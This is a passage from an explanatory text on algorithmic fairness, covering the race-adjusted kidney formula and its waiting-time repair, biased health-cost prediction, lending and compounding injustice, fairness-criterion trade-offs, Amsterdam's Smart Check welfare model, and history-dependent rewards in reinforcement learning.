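The kidney formulas estimated the right quantity poorly, but a tool can also fail by accurately estimating the wrong quantity. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes an example. A large American hospital used commercial software to choose patients for a programme of extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. Patients in the top 3% of predicted costs qualified automatically.

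Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs, so the cost predictions were sound. But at the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients found it harder to get care, so the software gave them lower scores. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers then worked with the software's maker on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced that gap by 84%.

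The hospital's software did not use race, yet it still understated how ill Black patients were, just as the kidney formulas did by including race. A ban on race in medical formulas would have caught only the kidney case, and for diabetes, leaving race out makes the score less accurate. It would have been more useful to check each number against what it stood for, comparing the eGFR with directly measured kidney function and the software's score with actual illness.

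### Giving the time back

The ban took effect on 27 July 2022 and applied only to new calculations (OPTN, 2022), so it did nothing for patients already on the list whose waiting time had started late. In December 2022 the OPTN's board unanimously approved a second rule to help them, which took effect on 5 January 2023 (UNOS, *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*). Hospitals had a year to tell every kidney candidate about the rule, search their lists for Black patients who should have qualified sooner, and send in the evidence. They must still check each new candidate. The aim is to give patients the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral formula (OPTN, *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*).

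The repair is also a goal condition. To qualify, a candidate must be listed as Black or African American, and the hospital must have a record of an eGFR that was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or below without it. The OPTN then moves the start of the candidate's waiting time back to the date of that result. Nobody has to judge how much a patient suffered or how much the hospital was to blame, which helps explain how the OPTN could process 14,849 adjustments by mid-January 2024.

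The new test has the usual faults of a threshold. If a patient's only surviving result is an unadjusted 20.4, the hospital has nothing to submit, even if a measurement a month later would have been 19.9. The test also leaves hospitals some discretion. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) sets out a committee's proposal that hospitals write down how they confirm a candidate's race, how they notify candidates and where they look for old results. The committee considered a standard list of places to look but thought it too prescriptive, since hospitals differ in size, resources and record systems. Two patients with the same medical history can therefore get different outcomes if one hospital searches harder than the other.

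Still, the repair is a good argument for explicit rules. The threshold and the formulas were both in writing and laboratories had kept many of the results, so the OPTN could identify people whom the adjustment had held back and work out each delay to the day, which for Welch was 2,417 days. If doctors had instead referred patients on their own judgment, influenced by the same belief about muscle, the harm might have been as great, but no one could have calculated how much waiting time each patient had lost.

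### Transplants after the change

In March 2026, Khazanchi, Fleishman and colleagues published the main national evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. It covers 181,314 adults on the active kidney list between January 2022 and June 2025, of whom 56,344 were Black. According to HCPLive, which gives the fullest figures, 21,119 candidates were credited with a total of 51,061 years of extra waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years, half the gains fell between 0.9 and 3 years, and the longest was just over 21 years.

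To see whether this led to more transplants, the researchers used an *interrupted time series*. They fitted a trend to the monthly transplant rate before the policy and checked for a jump or a change in slope afterwards. Among Black candidates, the rate jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). The rate among all other candidates did not change significantly.

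A slow improvement in kidney care would not produce a jump at that moment in only one group, so the timing is good evidence that the policy worked. The results for living-donor transplants also support this. Waiting time helps determine who gets a kidney from a deceased donor, but it hardly matters when a relative or friend donates one. If the extra waiting time caused the rise, living-donor transplants should not have changed much, and the researchers found no significant change in either group.

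The design is also weak because the researchers had only one year of data from before the policy, and the ban on race-based formulas came in the middle of that year. The study can't distinguish the policy's effect from that of anything else that began in early 2023 and helped Black candidates in particular. It also can't identify which patients would still be waiting without the policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 7,484 of the patients with extra time received a kidney during the study, but some of them would have got one anyway.

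The finding for other candidates needs more careful interpretation than it has received. Each donated kidney goes to one person, so when some patients move up the list, others must move down. Yet an editorial that accompanied the study described the data as "debunking faulty zero-sum concerns". Khazanchi was more cautious, telling Oza (2026) in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* that a growing supply of kidneys might explain the result. If so, other patients did no worse than before, but they might have done slightly better without the policy. That loss would be hard to detect because other candidates outnumbered Black candidates by more than two to one. Even if every extra kidney for a Black candidate had come from the rest of the list, the transplant rate for other candidates would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000.

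Other researchers have reached similar results by different methods. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, followed 166,099 candidates for 14 months on either side of the policy's start and adjusted for age, diagnosis, time on dialysis, insurance and other characteristics. Transplants from deceased donors became more frequent for Black adults but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list were falling anyway, with no apparent difference between the groups after the policy began. Most patients with extra time were still waiting when the analysis ended, so it was too early to say much about survival.

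After the jump, the transplant rate for Black candidates in Khazanchi and colleagues' data fell each month by 0.10 per 1,000 listings. Over two and a half years, the decline was about 3 per 1,000, more than half the initial gain. Garimella argues in HCPLive that the policy corrected a historical wrong and that the correction is now complete. Some fading is likely with any one-off credit, because patients leave the list once they have a kidney. But the rate for everyone else fell at the same pace, which suggests a cause that affected the whole list. White patients had the highest transplant rate throughout.

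### Patients whom the repair missed

Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer he was surprised that fewer than one in three Black candidates had received extra time. (21,119 is 37% of 56,344, so the two counts presumably cover different sets of people.) Some of the candidates who received no extra time had never lost any, but Obayemi and colleagues' study of Northwestern Medicine, the largest transplant centre in Illinois, shows how others could miss out. UNOS had identified 274 Black patients there as candidates for an adjustment, and 109 received one. Of the others, 26 already had a transplant, 26 had come off the list and 9 had died. The hospital could find no qualifying laboratory result for the remaining 104.

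The formula may not have delayed all 104 patients. The hospital could not tell which patients' proof had gone missing and which patients had never had a result in the relevant range. But much of the proof probably did go missing, because patients have blood tests in emergency rooms, doctors' offices and commercial laboratories, and the transplant centre may not have access to those records. Obayemi and colleagues also mention reports that some clinics had erased old race-based results that patients now need as proof. At two other centres, 26% and 54% of the patients under review were credited with waiting time.

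People who saw no doctor until their kidneys failed have no old results to find, just as the city's neglected district had no violations on file. Khazanchi told Oza that the policy inherently favours people who had regular care, and that it might be making some inequities "a little bit worse". Jesse Schold, a transplant researcher at the University of Colorado, found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received an adjustment, with large differences between centres. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026) reports his view that better access to care probably meant better access to old records. Obayemi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in neighbourhood deprivation between patients who did and did not get time back, but their sample of 274 patients at one hospital was too small to rule one out.

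The policy doesn't help anyone who never reached the list. NYU Langone Health's *Most People Seeking a Kidney Transplant Never Reach the Waitlist* (2026) describes a study of 720,348 people of all races whose doctors had referred them for a transplant. Only 19% completed the evaluation, and 48% never started it. The figures for restored time also leave out any Black patient whose high eGFR delayed a referral and who then died or became too ill for surgery.

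The correction came too late to help Welch. His hospital made him inactive on the list in October 2022 because of his poor health, which meant he could no longer receive a kidney. The hospital found the 2011 blood test about a year later, and the OPTN added 2,417 days to his waiting time and 6.62 points to his score.

### Objections to a race-conscious repair

Only candidates listed as Black or African American can receive the extra time. Poff gives the example of a candidate listed as White, whom the hospital would not assess at all. A critic can object that a public system should not sort patients by race, even to undo an earlier sorting.

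America First Legal, a conservative legal group, has argued along these lines against other transplant policies. Washington Examiner's *HHS faces transparency lawsuit over race-focused organ transplant reforms under Biden* (2025) reports the group's view that federal law requires hospitals to allocate organs by medical criteria. It mainly objected to a Medicare payment scheme that encouraged hospitals to draw up plans for reducing disparities between groups. Fox News' *RFK Jr. calls for reforms to organ donation system practices* says America First Legal believes the scheme violates civil rights law and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In June 2026 the Medicare agency sided with the critics. According to The Federalist's *Trump Admin Ends Biden’s Organ-Transplant-By-Race Policy* (2026), its new rule states that allocation should rest on "objective and measurable medical criteria"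 and not on race. These disputes did not concern the waiting-time adjustments, but a court could apply the same principle to them.

The adjustments would withstand it better than the payment scheme did. Each one depends on a dated blood test from the patient and applies the medical criterion the OPTN had always meant to apply. The adjustments consider race because the old formulas did, and a patient whom the laboratory treated as White cannot have lost waiting time to the formulas' race adjustment. The OPTN could probably meet most of the legal objection by rewording the eligibility test to offer the time to anyone whose hospital relied on a race-adjusted figure above 20 when the unadjusted figure was 20 or below. That would cover nearly the same people and also help mixed-race patients whose race the list records differently from the laboratory.

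A harder objection is that the adjustment can backdate waiting time too far. Under the ordinary rule, waiting time based on an eGFR result cannot begin before the patient registers. Welch's adjustment took him back to 2011, almost eight years before he registered. A White patient with a result of 19 in 2011, whose doctor also did nothing until dialysis, would have waiting time only from 2018. The adjustment assumes that a correct figure would have led promptly to a referral and a place on the list, but the NYU study suggests that for many people it would not have. Some patients have therefore probably received more waiting time than they would have had if the formula had never existed, which disadvantages the people now behind them.

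No one can tell which patients those are, so any rule may be unfair to someone. It seems fairer to give the benefit of the doubt to the patients the formula held back, because the transplant system accepted that formula for decades. A White patient who was too poor to see a specialist in 2011 may need a kidney just as badly and have lost just as many years. But that patient's complaint is about how the country distributes medical care, which reviewing old laboratory reports can't resolve.

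## When the score is accurate but reflects past injustice

The kidney formulas produced a wrong number, so the OPTN could correct it and restore the waiting time people had lost. A lender whose default estimates are correct has no such error to fix. If people in one neighbourhood default more often because banks excluded their parents, better data will still show that they are a higher risk.

### Two neighbourhoods and one cut-off

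Suppose that for forty years banks refused to lend in Riverside, whatever the applicant earned, but lent freely in neighbouring Hillside. Riverside families rented and built up no home equity, so today they have less to fall back on when someone loses a job. The refusals ended long ago. A bank now receives 1,000 mortgage applications from each neighbourhood and approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%. For simplicity, assume that every applicant's risk is either 5% or 20% and that the bank's estimates are exactly right.

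| | Hillside | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 5% risk | 800 | 400 |
| Applicants with a 20% risk | 200 | 600 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| Overall default rate if everyone got a loan | 8% | 14% |

The bank considers savings, income and past debts, but never the applicant's address. It treats people with the same risk alike, as advocates of a single threshold recommend.

Suppose the average Hillside applicant's family has £50,000 and the average Riverside applicant's family has £30,000. A family that repays its mortgage ends up £20,000 better off than if it had kept renting, and a family that defaults ends up £40,000 worse off. Of Hillside's 800 borrowers, 760 repay and 40 default, for a total gain of £13.6 million, or £13,600 per applicant. Riverside has half as many borrowers and gains £6,800 per applicant. The gap between the neighbourhoods grows from £20,000 to £26,800.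 When the applicants' children want mortgages, the bank will look at savings again, and Riverside's will still be lower.

### Compounding an earlier wrong

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, focuses on what Mitchell and colleagues call societal bias, where accurate data reflect the effects of injustice. Critics of algorithms mostly complain about inaccurate data. Hellman expects inaccuracy to decrease as data collection improves, but expects societal bias to remain.

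Her argument runs as follows:

1. Someone has suffered an injustice.
2. A second party takes that injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision about the victim.
3. The decision deepens or entrenches the harm that the injustice did.
4. The second party therefore bears some responsibility for the additional harm, even though someone else committed the original wrong. In Hellman's term, it *compounds* the injustice.
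5. This gives the second party a moral reason not to make the decision, though other reasons can outweigh it.

Hellman's clearest case is a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner has beaten her. The higher price is actuarially correct, since abused women are more likely to die during the policy, but it adds a financial harm to the harm of the abuse. An employer who turns down a badly schooled applicant is less directly connected to the original injustice, because the employer objects to her poor skills and not to her schooling. Hellman thinks the employer still compounds the injustice, since it chose the hiring criteria knowing how unequal the schools were. The Riverside bank is in much the same position. It acts on low savings, which result from the old refusals, and its own refusal keeps the savings low.

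Replacing one predictor with another may not help. Hellman imagines a lender that knows discrimination has held down black applicants' salaries and decides to predict repayment from credit history, health and marital status instead. But discrimination may have hurt applicants on those measures too, since low-paid men are less likely to marry and the stress of discrimination affects health. A machine-learning system might find predictors less affected by injustice. Hellman would welcome that, but thinks designers would have to tell the system to look for them.

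The principle is less demanding for the bank than it may seem. Hellman accepts that someone may leave an abusive partner even if the partner's violence stems from abuse in childhood and the separation will hurt him further. She also accepts that in lending and hiring, the principle may help only people who just miss the cut-off. The reason is that the bank's expected loss rises with the applicant's risk. A 10% cut-off makes sense for a bank that earns £5,000 on a repaid loan and loses £45,000 on a default. Lending to someone with an 11% risk then costs it £500 on average, and lending to someone with a 20% risk costs it £5,000. A duty not to compound injustice might plausibly outweigh a £500 loss, but it is much less clear that it outweighs the £5,000 expected loss on each of Riverside's 600 refused applicants, all of whom are at 20%.

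The bank also doesn't need proof that the old refusals caused a particular family's low savings. Hellman thinks good evidence is enough, and that the reason becomes stronger as the causal link becomes more likely.

### Replies on the bank's behalf

Hellman accepts that the bank did nothing to Riverside, so she does not ask it to pay compensation. Her principle concerns how people should now treat a victim of injustice, whoever was at fault.

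Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, takes this reply further. A bank considers savings because they help people repay, and it would do so even if nobody had ever been excluded. It therefore doesn't use the exclusion itself, even though the exclusion explains why the savings are low. Eidelson compares the bank to a state that uses a personality test to decide on early release. Child abuse may have made a prisoner more prone to violence, but the state considers only how prone to violence the prisoner is, and it owes this prisoner what it owes anyone equally dangerous, equally badly off and equally responsible for their situation. Hellman's insurer is different because it uses the abuse itself. Eidelson attributes the discomfort in that case to the suggestion that the insurer finds the abuse acceptable, since it treats the abuse as a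 pricing factor, and to the fact that it is generally bad to add burdens to people who are badly off through no fault of their own. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, also doubts that Hellman has found a separate duty. He thinks a duty not to harm people who are already unjustly worse off explains the same intuitions better.

Two applicants both have a 20% risk and the same small savings. The Riverside applicant's parents could not get a mortgage, while the Hillside applicant's parents spent everything on a long illness. Under Hellman's principle, the bank has a reason to lend to the Riverside applicant that it may not have for the Hillside applicant. If what matters is how badly off people are through no fault of their own, the bank has the same reason to lend to both. Hellman leaves open whether compounding misfortune is wrong, as well as compounding injustice.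 If it is, the bank has little need to know either family's history.

Eidelson still objects to what the bank does, because it sustains *patterned inequality*, where disadvantage follows a visible trait such as race. Employers and lenders learn to use the trait as a shortcut, people who expect rejection invest less in themselves, and their neighbours have too few contacts or resources to help. Accurately picking the best prospects keeps the pattern going. It may even worsen the pattern, because disadvantaged people who would do well often look, on paper, like people who wouldn't. This objection concerns only future effects, and Eidelson says it would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently.

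Eidelson seems right that looking at savings is unlike using a record of abuse. A drawback of his own account is that a refused applicant in Riverside would say the bank had wronged her, yet her claim would depend on whether lending to her would help break up a social pattern. Hellman, in a published reply that Eidelson quotes, suggests that their intuitions may simply differ. A bank following Hellman has to ask what caused the low savings, while one following Eidelson has to predict how its loans will affect the neighbourhood.

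A more practical reply is that failed loans harm borrowers. Whether this justifies the refusals depends on how much a default costs the family. A Riverside family with a 20% risk has an 80% chance of gaining £20,000 and a 20% chance of losing £40,000, so the loan leaves it £8,000 better off on average, and the cut-off protects the bank rather than the family. If a default cost the family more than £80,000, it would lose money on average, and refusing the loan would help it. Eidelson describes such a case, in which a bank relaxes its criteria and many of its new borrowers end in foreclosure or bankruptcy, worse off than without the loan. The stricter rule could then be better for the disadvantaged group even though it produces a larger gap in approvals. A score that predicts default does not measure the harm default does to the family, so the bank would have to find that out separately.

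The remaining reply is that redress is a job for public policy. Lending to all 600 refused applicants would cost the bank £3 million on average and bring their families £4.8 million. One bank's shareholders arguably shouldn't have to pay for what a whole industry did, and a bank that made these loans might lose business to rivals that didn't. Hellman makes the same point about insurers and concludes that a law may have to bind all of them. She cites a count of 42 American states that ban at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence. In Riverside, a public guarantee could cover the bank's £3 million cost.

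Eidelson raises a further difficulty: rules of this sort mostly help people near the borderline. An employer might do more good by ignoring such rules and giving the money it saved to the very worst off. Likewise, the poorest families in Riverside never apply for a mortgage, so a looser cut-off would not help them. This is a good argument about who should pay, but it does less to justify the bank's refusals when no government has acted, because they keep widening the gap in the meantime.

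### Adding a fairness criterion

Many designers would respond to the Riverside figures by adding a *group fairness criterion* to the rule. This is a statistical condition that compares decisions or errors across groups. The bank already meets one such criterion, *calibration* within each group. In both Hillside and Riverside, 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk score go on to default.

A different criterion, *equal error rates*, requires the bank to refuse the same share of reliable borrowers in each group and to approve the same share of those who would default. The bank meets neither requirement.

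| | Hillside | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate among people scored at 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Default rate among people scored at 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Would repay, but the bank refuses them | 160 of 920 (17%) | 480 of 860 (56%) |
| Would default, but the bank approves them | 40 of 80 (50%) | 20 of 140 (14%) |

A reliable borrower in Riverside is more than three times as likely to be refused as one in Hillside. ProPublica made a similar complaint about COMPAS in 2016, reporting that the tool wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The tool's defenders answered that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending for both groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts how computer scientists then showed that no imperfect tool can meet both standards when the groups' underlying rates differ. Jon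 Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published one proof, and Alexandra Chouldechova published another.

Chouldechova's version comes down to counting. Let p be a group's default rate, v the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and m the share of would-be defaulters whom the bank approves by mistake. Then:

share of reliable borrowers refused = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

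In Hillside that is 0.087 × 4 × 0.5, or 17%, and in Riverside it is 0.163 × 4 × 0.857, or 56%. If the bank made v and m the same in both places, the share of reliable borrowers it refuses would still differ, because p/(1 − p) is nearly twice as large in Riverside. Apart from trivial rules, the bank can make all three equal only if the default rates are equal or its predictions are perfect.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves. People who would repay have an average score of 7.6% in Hillside and 13.4% in Riverside, wherever the threshold is set.

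The bank could equalise its error rates, for example by approving about 144 of the Riverside applicants with a 20% risk and refusing about 242 of the Hillside applicants with a 5% risk, choosing both by lot. In each neighbourhood, it would then refuse 42% of the applicants who would repay and approve 35% of those who would default. But it would be turning away low-risk applicants at random, and a refusal would no longer indicate the same risk in both places. About 12% of the people refused in Hillside would have defaulted, against 20% in Riverside.

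### What a criterion leaves out

Choosing between these criteria means deciding what the rule is for. An investor who buys the bank's loans needs calibrated scores. Reliable borrowers in Riverside care more about how often the bank turns away people like them. Someone worried about patterned inequality might look at approval rates and ignore both kinds of error.

Some philosophers have argued that fairness requires one particular criterion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Brian Hedden defends calibration because he thinks a score should be equally good evidence about everyone. Lily Hu answers that unless a score is perfectly accurate, one calibrated for black and white people, or for men and women, will be miscalibrated for some other group to which the same people belong. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King look at the ratio between the two kinds of error. If a bank tolerates many more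 wrongful refusals per bad loan in Riverside than in Hillside, they take that as a first sign that it cares less about Riverside.

Narayanan thinks that unequal error rates are worth knowing about because they can alert people to discrimination in the wider system, but that nobody should treat a fairness measure as a constraint to satisfy. How strongly to correct a disparity is a question of values, and he thinks it needs open political argument. The Riverside figures fit this view, since the gap between 17% and 56% is a good reason to investigate but would be a poor reason to start refusing safe applicants by lot.

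None of the criteria can explain why Riverside's default rate is higher, because they use only the group, the score, the decision and the outcome. Both tables would be identical if a flood had wiped out Riverside's savings ten years ago and no bank had ever refused anyone there. The philosopher Kasirzadeh argues more generally that current work on algorithmic fairness does not accommodate structural injustice, which arises from how institutions and social arrangements work together.

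This omission matters a great deal for Hellman but hardly at all for Eidelson, since the future effects are the same whatever the cause. A bank that agreed with Hellman could still write an explicit rule, such as accepting a risk of up to 12% from anyone whose parents lived in Riverside during the forty years. Like the kidney adjustment, this rule would depend on a record of what happened, and making two error rates match would not achieve the same thing.

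### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to choose a criterion in practice. Caseworkers there check welfare applications for irregularities and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more real errors and treat vulnerable groups fairly.

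The city had reason to be careful, because the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and ethnic background. The designers picked a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. Applications scoring above 0.56 went for further checks. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee would then confirm that the case deserved investigation, another would investigate and a third would decide.

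The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned from what earlier staff had thought worth pursuing. If they had been quicker to find fault with migrants, the model would learn the same bias. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. Unlike the Riverside bank, the city could not know that its scores were accurate.

In 2022 it tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results:

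| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, and on the last it was harder on Dutch ones. The arithmetic is the same as in Riverside. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch cases in the data were labelled as deserving investigation, against about 60% of the non-Dutch cases. None of the four measures could show whether that difference came from the applications or from the judgment of the people who labelled them.

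Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it reasoned that a needless investigation does real harm and that every group should bear an equal part of it. It decided against equalising the share of flags that were wrong, which it saw as a measure of efficiency. Most institutions never choose a purpose deliberately, as Amsterdam did, but its choice would still leave honest non-Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than honest Dutch ones, because a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch applications were sound to begin with. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would flag about 28% of the sound Dutch applications and 37% of the sound non-Dutch ones.

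To close the gap, the data team reweighted the training data. Among the cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western nationalities. They did the opposite among the cases that hadn't. Before reweighting, the model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities. In tests afterwards, it wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of both groups. It was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

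However, Lighthouse Reports found that other gaps grew. The share of flags that were wrong differed more between the groups, and full-time parents, a group the city had not checked for bias, were at a greater disadvantage. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a correction for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women worse off, and that nobody could test every such combination. The procedure also did not require the city to find out how unfair past investigators had been to migrants, and it would have made the same correction if they had been fair.

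The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, another step that institutions rarely take. The caseworkers erred in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often, which made the reweighted model look like an improvement.

The live pilot began in the spring of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also sent more people for investigation than before and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. The threshold may be part of the explanation. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flag about 7% of people, so a score of 0.56 did not mean a 56% chance that something was wrong. A higher threshold would have reduced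 the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports does not think the threshold explains the reversed bias.

The city's own account, on its research platform openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model. If they didn't, any comparison between the two methods is unreliable. "Inconclusive" may be the fairest description of the bias result. If the 1,600 applicants were half women and half men, and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of them, a 22% difference would mean that about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

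Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project's manager had wanted another year to refine it. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had asked the city to drop the idea, arguing that it was disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed some variables, including age, but went ahead. The city estimated that it spent about €535,000 on the project.

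Screening then went back to the caseworkers, whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that going back was also a decision, though people hardly treated it as one. He has a point, because "certain not to discriminate" is a goal condition and the city applied it only to the model. If the aim was to spread wrongful investigations fairly, the city should have used whichever method did that better, or kept testing until it knew which one did. The benefit recipients' council had a better reason for stopping, because its members objected to both methods and to the suspicion behind them. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had not applied.

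### How people weigh accuracy against bias

Many people would share Amsterdam's preference for human judgment. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 777 people in the United States about decisions on mortgages, hiring, prison sentences and medical insurance. For mortgages, 72.5% found it acceptable for an employee to assess the risk, and 46.2% for an automated system to do so. The gap was similar for hiring, smaller for prison sentences and almost zero for medical insurance.

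The participants also had to choose between accuracy and fairness, and most chose accuracy: 80% for prison, 78% for insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for hiring. This is weak evidence of support for the Riverside bank, because the question differed from that case. Bosri and colleagues described bias as favouring one group, and their example was a hiring system that favours brunettes, but blondes have no history of being excluded. The fairest option also came with "highly incorrect" results for everyone, which few people would choose. Some participants said that favouring a group was better than marginalising one, although Bosri and colleagues point out that the consequences are much the same. The researchers chose the milder word, "favouring", to reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer, and they accept that another wording might have produced different results.

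The same people ranked fairness differently when the alternative changed. When they chose between fairness and the privacy of the people whose data had trained the system, 76% put fairness first for hiring, but 60% put privacy first for mortgages. These results make it hard to infer a general priority that a designer could build in, and they support Narayanan's view that each institution has to debate the question.

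Participants discussed the past more in their written comments. One worried that a mortgage system would learn to treat similar applicants as higher risks and so perpetuate discrimination. Another wanted employees to notice when someone who once looked risky was now in a better position. The paper's title comes from a comment on the prison scenario that "people can change, and patterns can be broken". This was one person's remark, though others made similar points about what a human could see and a system would miss.

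An accurate score already accounts for people who do better than their record suggests. Of the 600 people the bank refuses in Riverside, 480 would have repaid. The bank can't tell which 480, and as long as it refuses all 600, none of them gets the chance to show that they would repay.

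## Goals that depend on what happened before

The Riverside bank could make an exception for people whose parents had been unable to borrow, and the transplant system moved patients' start dates back. Each rule takes account of the past through a single recorded fact. Computer scientists have asked more generally what kinds of goal a designer can state for a program that makes a series of decisions. The most common format for stating these goals leaves out the past unless the designer adds it.

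### One reward for each step

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some *state*, which is the information it has about the situation, and it takes an *action*. The action leads to a new state, perhaps partly by chance, and produces a numerical *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, either an action or a probability for each possible action. The program searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. The designer specifies the goal by choosing the rewards. Most designers use a *Markovian reward*, which depends only on the current state and action, not on how the program reached that state.

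The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly which conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

### One bed and two wards

Suppose a hospital has one spare bed. Every morning, wards A and B each have a patient who needs it, and the two patients are equally ill. A program gives the bed to one ward for the day. The hospital wants the wards to take turns.

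The state is the same every morning, with one bed and two patients. A Markovian reward therefore consists of only two numbers, one for giving A the bed and one for giving it to B. If the numbers differ, the best policy gives the bed to the patient with the higher number every day. If they are equal, every schedule earns the same total, including one in which A gets the bed ten days in a row.

The policy has the same limitation as the reward. A program with no record of yesterday cannot take turns, so its fairest option is to toss a coin each morning. Each ward would get the bed on half the days on average, but in about one ten-day period in nine, one ward would get it on at least eight days.

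The hospital can fix both problems by adding to the state a counter that records how many more days A has had than B. The reward can then be 1 on each day that ends with neither ward more than one day ahead, and 0 on all other days.

| Ten-day schedule | Total if every day's use earns 1 | Total with the counter |
|---|---|---|
| ABABABABAB | 10 | 10 |
| AAAAABBBBB | 10 | 3 |
| AAAAAAAAAA | 10 | 1 |

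The new reward is still Markovian because the count is now part of the current state. Kidney patients' waiting time is the same kind of counter.

In principle, a designer could make any reward Markovian by putting the whole history into the state. But after a year the hospital would have 2^365 possible histories, and no state would ever occur twice. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) mention this difficulty in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* as one reason to study rewards that ignore history. The designer needs a short summary of the past that keeps whatever matters for fairness.

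Abel and colleagues proved that no Markovian reward can express some goals, whether a goal is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. One of their examples applies to the hospital. Suppose a bed becomes free in the east wing and then another in the west wing, and the hospital wants wards A and B to get one each. Both acceptable arrangements should earn the same total, and the unacceptable ones should earn less. But the two acceptable arrangements together use four rewards, one for each ward in each wing. Giving both beds to A and giving both to B together use the same four rewards, so at least one of those arrangements must earn at least as much as the acceptable ones. Recording which ward got the east bed would solve the problem.

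Such goals are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments. In nearly every setting, Markovian rewards could not express some of these sets, and failures were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike. The researchers also devised a fast procedure that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, as long as the designer can describe the environment completely.

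### Fairness at the end and along the way

The hospital uses its counter to check for fairness every day, but it could have checked only on the tenth. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) shows why the timing matters by comparing two plans for sending 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries. The first plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months and then does the same for country B. The second sends each country 10,000 doses a month for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan. The first plan is cheaper, but it leaves country B with no vaccine for the first two months.

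For any history, Alamdari and colleagues record how well each party has done so far, such as how many doses it has received, and combine these records into a fairness score. They define four kinds of fairness, depending on when the check takes place:

- *Long-term* fairness depends only on the position at the end.
- *Periodic* fairness depends on checks at regular intervals, such as every month.
- *Anytime* fairness depends on a check after every step.
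- *Bounded* fairness depends on checks whenever a stated condition holds, such as after every million doses.

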